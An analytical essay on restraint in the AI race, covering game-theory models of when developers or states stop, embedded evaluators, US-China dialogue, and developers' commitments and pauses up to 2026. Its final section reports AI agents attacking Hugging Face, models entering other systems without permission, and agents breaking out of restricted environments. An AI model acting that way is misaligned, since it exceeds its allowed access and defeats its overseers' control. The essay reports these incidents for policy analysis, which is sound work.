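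If each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither will advance its technology past a certain level. This is the level at which a company would stop if its rival were frozen there too, because the proportional gain in profit from going slightly further equals the added danger. Suppose both companies have reached it. If one stops, the other sees that its rival will advance no further and stops too. Each company knows this, so neither goes on. The same reasoning applies to more than two companies.

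In the model, the last company still developing will also go at least as far as it would if its rival had made no progress. This is because a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from a company's own.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows how far apart these points can be. Each company's potential revenue grows at a rate of 0.3 per unit of technology, and the more advanced company gets a larger share of it. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. With moderate competition for market share, the floor is about 1.9 and the ceiling about 3.5 by their formulas. If the two companies could commit to a common stopping point, they would choose about 1.0, because one company's gain in share is the other's loss. Perfect visibility thus prevents an endless race but still lets them go well past the point that would be best for both.

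A company has less reason to stop first when news of its stop reaches its rival late. Until the news arrives, the rival keeps advancing, so the company that stopped loses profits to it and the danger continues. If the lag is long enough, neither company gains by stopping first if the other will race until it hears the news. Racing until disaster is then an equilibrium, though stopping may be one too. In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, with time measured in years, this happens when the average lag exceeds 15 years. The example assumes an extreme hazard, equivalent to a 63 per cent chance of disaster in each year of racing, which makes a joint stop very valuable.

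With faster news, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each company would rather stop second because it then keeps a small lead. The result is a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will stop first. If the average lag in the example is one month, stopping first is worth about 9.1 times current annual profits and stopping second about 9.6 times. But each year in which both keep racing costs each company about 7.5 times current annual profits, so holding out for more than a month costs more than it can gain. Fudenberg and Koh find that once news travels fast enough, the expected overshoot past the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

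Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each company is sure the other is willing to stop. They then suppose that a rival may be "crazy", meaning that it never stops, whatever it sees. A dominance seeker that ignored the shared hazard would behave the same way. Trust here only means believing that the rival isn't like this. It doesn't require goodwill, because the companies willing to stop in the model care only about profit.

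Two companies can stop together at an agreed time, or one can go first and hope that the other follows. What happens depends on how much they trust each other:

- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even if both companies are in fact willing to stop.
- With medium trust, stopping together is an equilibrium, but so is racing forever, and neither company would go first.
- With high trust, a company gains by going first if it thinks the other is likely to hold out. Endless racing between two willing companies becomes unlikely.

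With a two-year lag in the main example, high trust begins when each company is 17 per cent sure of the other. The chance that two willing companies race forever is at most 4.4 per cent if each is 50 per cent sure of the other, and below 0.3 per cent if each is 80 per cent sure.

Faster detection helps a company that stops first, because its rival follows sooner, but it can undermine an agreement to stop together. At the agreed time, each company is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Slow detection discourages this, because the company prolongs the danger while it waits. With faster detection, waiting adds less danger, so each company waits for the other and neither stops.

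The table gives the trust required in the main example, worked out from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.

| Average detection lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 year | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 6 months | 18.5% | 7.9% |

Two companies that are each 8.3 per cent sure of the other can stop together when the monitoring lag is four years. If better monitoring cuts the lag to two years or one, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. At six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile and restraint is possible again. Improving monitoring can therefore do harm unless the improvement is large enough.

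These percentages are low only because the example is so dangerous that a company loses little by stopping when its rival does not. If the hazard were 0.6 a year instead of 1, two companies with a two-year lag would each need to be at least 38 per cent sure that the other would stop. Monitoring cannot replace trust entirely, because even with instant detection, each company in the main example must be about 4.7 per cent sure of the other.

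The model assumes that a stop is permanent, but real companies can resume. Fudenberg and Koh expect that the threat to resume could support an earlier stop but could also cause a race to continue past the ceiling. They also consider AI models that remain dangerous after development ends. In that case, a company stops only if continuing would raise the danger enough relative to the danger it already faces. If the existing danger is high, the company has less future income to protect, so it may race for longer.

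### Signals that a dominance seeker would not send

Detection reveals whether a rival has stopped, but the trust in these calculations must come from another source. Political scientist Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) examines how states earn trust. It emphasises costly signals, which are concessions large enough that an untrustworthy state would rather not make them. Its main case is the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan and announced large unilateral cuts to his army. A Soviet leader who still planned to expand would have wanted to keep those forces, so Western governments had reason to think better of him.

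A signal that lowers the sender's payoff does not necessarily show whether the sender seeks security or dominance. In the payoff tables used earlier, both types get 2 from mutual racing. If a signal persuades the rival to hold back, the security seeker gets 4 from mutual restraint, and the dominance seeker gets 4 by racing against a restrained rival. Both gain 2 points from being trusted, so both will send a signal that lowers their payoff by 1.5 points, and neither will send one that lowers it by 2.5.

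A signal distinguishes a security seeker from a dominance seeker only if it hurts the dominance seeker more. Suppose a step lowers a developer's payoff by 1.5 points, and lowers the payoff from racing against a restrained rival by a further point, perhaps because an inspector would expose the racing early. The security seeker ends up with 2.5 and takes the step. The dominance seeker would end up with 1.5 whether it then raced or held back, so it skips the step and races openly, which gets it 2.

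Publishing safety research is weak evidence that a company seeks security rather than dominance. A company seeking dominance gives up little by publishing it, and gains recruits, a better reputation and a lower risk of a disaster that would also end its own lead. Publishing discoveries that make models more capable would hurt such a company much more, because it would lose its head start. But a company seeking security might also withhold these discoveries, since careless developers could use them, so withholding them proves little about a company's motives.

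A unilateral pause can be much stronger evidence, because the company gives up its rank, which is what a dominance seeker wants most. The evidence is weak if the company is far ahead, if its next model wasn't ready anyway, or if it stops releasing models but keeps training them. Rivals also have to be able to see the pause, or it is no better evidence than a statement. A short pause is weak evidence too, since a dominance seeker might gladly stop for a month to make its rival stop for a year.

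A long pause is dangerous for honest companies too. A security seeker most fears holding back alone, so the most convincing signal may be too risky for it to send. Two companies could instead take small steps in turn, each waiting for the other to match its last step before taking another. Each step risks less, but a patient dominance seeker could match the small steps and defect at a large one.

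Admitting outside evaluators is a more credible sign of restraint. Every company that does so loses some secrecy, but one that plans to break its promises also risks being caught. This works only if the evaluators can see a breach and are free to report it. If the company decides what they see and publish, it can admit them with little risk even if it seeks dominance.

Even if a developer seeking dominance wouldn't send a particular signal, one seeking profit might, since it will pay for any signal that earns back its cost. This may not matter much for mutual restraint, because a profit-seeking developer can also keep to a common pace if a disaster would ruin it.

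### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer, with access much like an employee's. Embedding evaluators is the first step of Amodei's plan for pacing. He wants them to check that companies keep their safety commitments, to report incidents, and to assess both the finished models and how companies train them. He compares them to the supervisors that banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Anthropic committed to this step in September 2026 without waiting for its rivals. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow.

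Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the evaluation work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

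Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that in October it began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It was also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for its results. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help to monitor and debug training. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four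 firms*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

The terms of METR's arrangement with Anthropic differ considerably from those of Apollo's with OpenAI, as the table shows. The details of METR's arrangement come from Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, and those of Apollo's from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

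| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Code, data, training results and model versions needed to check four agreed claims |
| What the company keeps back | User data, legal matters and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
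| Staff | Employees may share almost anything else | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Publication | Anthropic can ask for redactions in set categories but cannot forbid publication | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This makes it harder for OpenAI to hide a problem by restricting access, since readers can at least learn where the gaps are.

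Critics think OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz considers the four organisations good choices and welcomes the work, but agrees that it doesn't meet the September pledge.

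The commitments also differ in how much they reveal about motive. Anthropic made its pledge before anyone required it to, while OpenAI's matched a rival's public offer. OpenAI has since presented its programme as support for the White House Accord, which it had already signed, and keeping an existing promise reveals less about what a company wants. Even so, giving METR access to its largest training run is a real concession for OpenAI, and a company with something to hide would find it harder to make.

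By the end of November 2026, outsiders had begun work at Anthropic and had signed agreements with OpenAI. They can mainly verify whether models misbehave and whether safeguards would catch the misbehavior. This is useful evidence about the shared hazard, but it isn't directly about what a rival wants to know. If Apollo finds that OpenAI's models haven't tried to subvert their controls, Anthropic still won't know how fast OpenAI is developing its next model.

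OpenAI could also speed up once a review of six weeks or four months had ended. Ongoing access of the kind Amodei proposed would deal with this problem. A report published months after the evidence was gathered would do little to shorten the detection lag, but prompt public warnings would help.

Evaluators could check a company's pace without revealing its secrets. Anthropic treats information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and wants evaluators to examine what it cannot publish and report their conclusions. Evaluators could confirm in the same way that a company had stayed below any speed limit that the companies or a government set. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could check both against the same limit. It could do this through the kind of separate contracts that Felstead finds easier to defend under competition law.

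## Restraint between states

METR could check whether Anthropic and OpenAI keep to the same limit on development speed, but its checks would not show either company how fast developers in China are moving. American developers cite foreign rivals as a reason not to slow down, as Amodei does when he warns of leaving AI to authoritarian powers. The US government has a similar reason not to make them slow down. In November 2026, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

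American companies say they can't slow down because nobody restrains their foreign rivals, and the government says it can't restrain the companies because those rivals would catch up. The two arguments support each other, but the companies have the better excuse. A company can't bind a Chinese developer, whereas the American government can offer to limit its own companies if China does the same.

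### How long a lead lasts

American companies could also slow down together without a foreign agreement, as long as they stayed ahead. *America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, claims that only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether the United States could control the pace of AI development alone. It points out that the case for global coordination rests on the fear that China would otherwise overtake the United States.

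The time a lead gives the leaders depends on how much they slow down. The table shows the lead in months of full-speed work and assumes that the foreign rival develops at full speed throughout.

| Lead at the start | Lead lasts at three-quarters speed | Lead lasts at half speed | Lead lasts at a full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 9 months | 36 months | 18 months | 9 months |
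| 18 months | 72 months | 36 months | 18 months |

A lead lasts much longer against a slower rival. If the rival develops at only 60 per cent of full speed, because it has fewer chips or relies on copying American models, a nine-month American lead would last 90 months with the United States at half speed. If the rival manages less than half speed, it never catches up. Washington's confidence in its lead can therefore support a slowdown as well as the policy Bessent favours, which is to protect the lead by developing quickly.

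A lead also makes domestic restraint more effective. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, the danger depends only on the more capable one. By the same logic, while American companies lead the world, their pace determines the danger. Once a foreign rival catches up and keeps racing, American restraint no longer reduces it.

Even then, a domestic rule could reduce the pressure to race. In Gan's model, which has no foreign rivals, the race is milder when there are fewer developers. If three of four developers were American and a rule made them act as one, the race would be more like a race between two developers. The comparison is rough, since three companies together are stronger than one.

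The prospect of losing the lead can undermine an agreement before the lead is gone. Suppose everyone knows the agreement will end in a certain month, and only the threat of renewed racing holds the companies back. Nobody can punish a breach in the final month, so each company breaks the agreement then. Each foresees this and breaks it a month earlier, and so on back to the start. Security seekers with the payoffs used earlier avoid this problem because they prefer restraint even in the last month if they expect their rivals to hold back. For other companies, the agreement needs either an uncertain end date or a law.

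### When a lagging state gambles

Being behind may also lead a country to take more risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that compete to be first to use a technology that brings a decisive military or political advantage. Each state's knowledge rises from level 1 to level 3 by chance over time. A state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait. At level 3 the technology is completely safe and always works. Before that, the most powerful version is also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides.

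Both states value a disaster at −1. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is enmity, a number between 0 and 1. Even bitter enemies would therefore rather lose than suffer a disaster.

An invented example shows why a state that is behind might use the technology early. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it tries its best version now, it has a 20 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Otherwise nothing happens and it loses later. With enmity of 0.6, waiting is worth −0.60 and trying is worth −0.10 − (0.7 × 0.6), or −0.52, so it tries. With only a 5 per cent chance of winning, trying would be worth −0.61 and it would wait. It would also wait if its chance of winning were still 20 per cent but enmity were only 0.3.

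A state that catches up has less reason to gamble, because it has an even chance of winning if it waits. It also knows more, so it can use a version as powerful as its old one at less risk. Whether a close race is safer than an unequal one therefore depends on hostility and on how good the lagging state's technology is. The table shows the pattern Stafford and colleagues find when the weaker, better-understood version carries little risk and the most powerful one a moderate risk.

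| Circumstances | The state that is behind | Two level states | More dangerous race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low hostility | Waits | Wait until the technology is safe | Neither |
| Moderate hostility, or high hostility and poor technology | Waits | Use the weaker, safer version | The close one |
| High hostility and fairly good technology | Gambles | Use the weaker, safer version | The unequal one |

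The leader may gamble too, because winning quickly would prevent the other state from causing a disaster. This suggests that American restrictions on chip exports would lower the danger if they left China too far behind to gamble, but raise it if they left a hostile China behind but still able to compete. Stafford and colleagues caution against trying to adjust the gap and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, less enmity never makes the race more dangerous.

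Safety research can make the race more dangerous. In one example from the model, with enmity of 0.3, both states use their most powerful versions of AI at once if each use has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20 per cent, both can hold back. By the model's formulas, reducing the risk of each use from 21 to 16 per cent would raise the chance that an unequal race ends in disaster from about 4 to about 17 per cent. A much larger reduction would make the race safer. When enmity is high, even a small reduction is more likely to help, because the states would use the dangerous version anyway.

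Enmity may come from either fear or a wish to dominate, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race. Stafford and colleagues consider only strategies in which states ignore each other's past conduct, so neither can reward restraint or punish a breach.

### Knowledge in return for restraint

States can do both in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary paper. Its title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons. In the paper, two states research AI. Each discovery brings ordinary benefits but might also be "transformative AI", which ends the contest. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states.

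Stafford and Trager propose that the lagging state stop its research and that the leader hand over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both start racing. Under the deal, the lagging state gets useful technology that the leader has already tested, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and both suffer fewer accidents.

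In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the other state would rather try to overtake it. If it is three or more ahead, the leader has so little to fear from a race that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Higher stakes can make the deal easier to reach. When the penalty for losing is reduced from 4 to 1 in the same example, the leader refuses to share no matter how far ahead it is, because it no longer fears a race enough.

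The leader could instead pay the lagging state to stop, but payments can fail where sharing knowledge works. The gap grows while the payments continue, until the lagging state is too far behind to threaten a race and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The lagging state can foresee this, so it starts racing while it still has a chance, and the leader, expecting that, never makes the offer. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the lagging state close enough to threaten a race.

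The deal can sometimes hold without good monitoring. A state that researches in secret has to leave its discoveries unused, and an accident could expose it. If transformative AI is probably far away, the secret work may not be worth these drawbacks. A leader that could hide its discoveries can instead promise to hand over something at fixed intervals.

Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without the bomb objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The superpowers then added guarantees of access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that at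 least one historian rejects the idea that this was a bargain, and that some research links civilian nuclear assistance to a higher chance that a state will seek weapons.

The proposal's main weakness is that it restrains only one side, while a mutual constraint would also have to limit the leader. The leader continues its research and reaches transformative AI first, and at that moment the other state loses its only means of enforcing the deal. A government that mainly feared accidents might accept this. One that feared what its rival would do with transformative AI would give up its protection in return for better ordinary technology.

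Knowledge may flow both ways between the United States and China. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that America's apparent lead in AI testing and safeguards is far from guaranteed, and that China has four years of experience with detailed AI regulation, including mandatory registration and testing of models. Some exchanges could reveal secrets or help a rival build more dangerous systems. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) identifies shared protocols and research into verification as suitable areas for cooperation.

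### Restraint by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), argue that states may restrain each other without any bargain. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly every kind of mental work. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would fear that the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. The state would therefore try to stop the project, perhaps by tampering with training or attacking the electricity supply, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. Because each state expects this, neither should make an open bid for dominance.

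Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the great powers. To stabilise it, they suggest that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and allow more transparency. The state that carries out sabotage acts out of fear, but its target may want dominance. The argument is attractive because deterrence could restrain such a target even if no reassurance would.

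Sabotage is a weaker deterrent than nuclear retaliation because it may destroy only a project, whereas nuclear retaliation destroys a country. Suppose that a state would gain 10 from a successful bid for superintelligence and lose 1 from a sabotaged one. The bid is worthwhile unless sabotage succeeds more than 91 per cent of the time. If sabotage also started a war in which the state lost 100, a 10 per cent chance of sabotage would be enough to deter the bid. The threat of sabotage therefore deters best when carrying it out would also be catastrophic for the state making the threat, but that gives its rival a reason to doubt that it would follow through.

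A saboteur also has to know when to act. It may miss a breakthrough that comes from better algorithms rather than a larger data centre, and a developer with copies of its model elsewhere could recover from an attack. A state that buries or disperses its computers to guard against sabotage looks as if it is preparing a bid for dominance. When attacking early has an advantage and protection looks like aggression, states are in the most dangerous of Jervis's four situations. Defenders of the idea can reply that covert sabotage is cheaper than bombing and less likely to start a war, and that even a modest chance of failure may discourage a government from investing heavily in a bid. But deniable attacks that only delay a project are also the least likely to deter.

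### A race that defeats its purpose

Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), start from a similar fear but recommend agreement instead. They address an American government that wants national security and believes superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. They argue that if this belief is right, China has the same reason to fear American success and might go to war to prevent it. Racing would also leave less time to learn how to control the technology. Even if the project succeeded and kept the technology under control, it could endanger liberal democracy by giving enormous power to the few people in charge.

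Katzke and Futerman conclude that each government should prefer mutual restraint to winning, which makes the game a stag hunt (they call it a "trust dilemma"). Their argument is unlikely to persuade a government that seeks dominance, which might accept all of these dangers for a chance at supremacy. A government could also reject the argument without being greedy if it thought its own project would stay under control and finish before anyone could attack.

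Fear of losing the race still makes restraint difficult. According to Lawfare, which also considers the race misguided, coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out against an opponent with AI-powered military dominance. That risk gives governments a reason to prefer that nobody race, but it also means they need more trust before they will stop.

### What governments could verify

A government that does not fully trust its rival could partly compensate by checking what the rival does. For example, it could count the rival's specialised chips, which the most capable models require in large numbers and which are easier to track than ideas.

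| Subject of the limit | What governments could check | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chip sales, data centres and their electricity use | Smuggled chips, undeclared sites and computing rented abroad |
| Training | Records of how chips are used, and interviews with staff | Runs split into smaller parts, and better algorithms |
| Deployment | Public releases and the tests that precede them | Use of unreleased models inside a company or government |

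Suppose a treaty required approval for any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, would do about 3 × 10²¹ in 90 days. A secret 90-day run at the threshold would need about 32,000 such chips, which would be hard to hide. A year-long run would need about 8,000. If better algorithms produced an equally capable model with a tenth of the calculations, 3,200 chips could train it in 90 days without needing approval. A fixed threshold would therefore restrain capability less as algorithms improved.

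AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside staff at labs and data centres, question employees and examine the hardware. It compares an unapproved training run to a plane trying to take off without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison is fair for data centres that governments have declared, but less convincing for hidden ones or where a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. The Straits Times reports that on 16 November 2026 the American Commerce Department extended its restrictions to overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

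Devices built into chips could help check compliance with the training limits. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes hardware that could show whether a chip had followed agreed rules without revealing everything else it had done. This hardware would have to become common in data centres that already hold many ordinary chips, and each government would want proof that the other had not hidden a backdoor in it.

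A company's internal use of unreleased models is harder to check. Inspectors could look for it, but they might also learn things that would help their own country catch up or choose targets for sabotage. A government may therefore refuse an inspection whether or not it is cheating.

### The ladder of agreements and the talks with China

Global cooperation is the last step of Amodei's plan for pacing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* describes a ladder of possible international agreements, from narrow bans to a full pause. Narrow bans require less trust, because a ban on one dangerous use need not change which country is ahead. A full pause would require governments to monitor nearly everything in the table above. Starting with narrow bans is sensible, but their success reveals little about a government's motives, because a government seeking dominance could also accept a ban on uses it never wanted.

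The United States and China are still near the bottom of this ladder. China's commerce ministry said they held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At a summit in Washington the same month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

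The two governments described the agreement in similar terms but gave it different names. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the Chinese foreign ministry called it the "China-US AI Dialogue", while the White House wrote of "super intelligence" and said that the leaders had agreed to use that term. The governments disagree more seriously about where global rules should come from. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesperson said the United Nations should be the main channel. That position is hard to reconcile with Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation".

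An incident channel could still reduce the danger, inherent in the security dilemma, that one state mistakes another's accident for an attack. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche as saying it is unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case. The investor Stephen Wu, also quoted there, asks whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who would answer at each end.

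Chinese negotiators apparently planned to take up these questions in November. The Chinese commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, listed among the likely topics common definitions of serious risks and rules on which incidents countries must report, how quickly, and what happens if they don't. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, had wanted the two countries to go further at their September meeting and start creating time for work on AI control.

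Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement. The Chinese account was more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Even on Bessent's account, the agreement covers how armies use AI and leaves both countries free to develop it at full speed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI is very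 unlikely for the foreseeable future.

The dialogue was to follow the Shenzhen meeting. The Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed it for 27 November, after a first round led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due that month and proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Neither report shows that the dialogue took place.

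## What developers have accepted and dropped, 2023–2026

No agreement between governments limits how fast anyone may develop AI, so the only restraint so far has come from the developers themselves. Since 2023 they have accepted some limits on their own development while nothing bound their rivals, but only limits that delayed them by days or weeks. For longer delays, they have reserved the right to do as their rivals do, or asked for a law. The table covers the main commitments and proposals up to early December 2026.

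| Commitment or proposal | Whom it binds | What it limits | What it depends on | Who checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards are inadequate (2023) | Anthropic | Training and release | Its own safeguards, with an exception for reckless rivals | Anthropic | Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 |
| Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | OpenAI | Development and release of dangerous models | Rivals' safeguards, under an exception | OpenAI | Outsiders cannot fully tell |
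| Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | Google DeepMind | Development and release of dangerous models | Whether other developers do the same | Google DeepMind | Outsiders cannot fully tell |
| September 2026 pause | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Its own repairs | OpenAI | Lasted 11 days |
| Embedded evaluators (September 2026) | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Secrecy, but not speed | Nothing at Anthropic; OpenAI followed | The evaluators | Work has begun at Anthropic |
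| White House Accord (September 2026) | Six companies | Controls and audits, but not speed | Each company's goodwill | Outside auditors | Too early to judge |
| Delay of the next model (November 2026) | Anthropic | Start of pretraining | Its own progress on safety | Anthropic; METR may be able to | Due to end in January at the earliest |
| 14-day wait (November 2026) | Anthropic | Use of new models to build better ones | Nothing | Anthropic | An experiment, just announced |
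| 60 to 90-day wait | American frontier developers | Use of new models to build better ones | Congress | A government agency | A proposal |
| Limits on superintelligence | Developers that agree to them | Capability relative to people | Agreement between developers | Nobody yet | A proposal |

### Promises with an exception for rivals

All three leading American developers have published frameworks, which are policies that set out the safeguards they need before they build or release more dangerous models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came first, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The October 2024 version said Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic would then be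 adding little to the total risk. If it did lower them, it would acknowledge how high that risk was and press the American government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause AI development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The previous policy had let the company excuse itself only if a competitor was reckless.

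OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a narrower exception, which lets the company relax its safeguards if it can confirm that a rival has released a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more careful than the rival. Google DeepMind's wording is the loosest of the three. The company describes its safeguards partly as recommendations to the whole industry, and says its own use of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

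Such a clause can be reasonable, at least where the danger is misuse. Suppose a rival's unprotected model gives terrorists a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and a second unprotected model would raise this to 11 per cent, because terrorists need only one. The second company's safeguards then prevent one percentage point of risk, where they would have prevented ten if the rival had been careful. The company might decide that this no longer justifies the delay. The argument is much weaker for accidents. If each company's model has an independent 10 per cent chance of escaping control, the second model raises the total risk from 10 to 19 per cent, so safeguards on it would still prevent nine percentage points of risk.

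A company can use the clause to escape its commitment if it also decides whether the clause applies. An outsider could at least hold OpenAI to its announcement and compare the two companies' safeguards. A "significant lead" is much harder to check, because a company knows its own unreleased models but has to guess at its rivals'. Even when companies apply such a clause honestly, it can lower standards. If three companies each promise only to be a little more careful than the least careful developer, a fourth company can set the standard for all of them.

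Security and profit each explain these clauses, which put a security seeker's preference in writing and protect a profit seeker from losing customers to a less careful competitor. The motive behind version 3.0 is therefore uncertain, but that version is the clearest case of a developer dropping a constraint that its rivals did not share.

In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, repeats the blog's verdict at the time that this was "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That is too dismissive if a law or a verified agreement could bring in the last rival, but without one the offer does not oblige Anthropic to slow down.

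### Pauses after accidents

Developers have also held back without waiting for others to do the same. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release for about four months in early 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account, the company thought the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by withholding it. But a company can keep using a model internally while withholding it from the public, so a delayed release reduces sales more directly than it slows development.

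OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their development work during the summer, after accidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI imposed a two-week stop on the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. By its own account, it also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests. On 31 August, the company announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Each company was repairing weaknesses that accidents had exposed, and the pauses were hardly an exchange of restraint between rivals.

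OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time it suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs, tightened its monitoring and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

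OpenAI ended its September training pause but did not announce the restart until 22 days later, on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A company that had slowed down in response would have waited twice as long as the pause had lasted to learn that OpenAI was training again.

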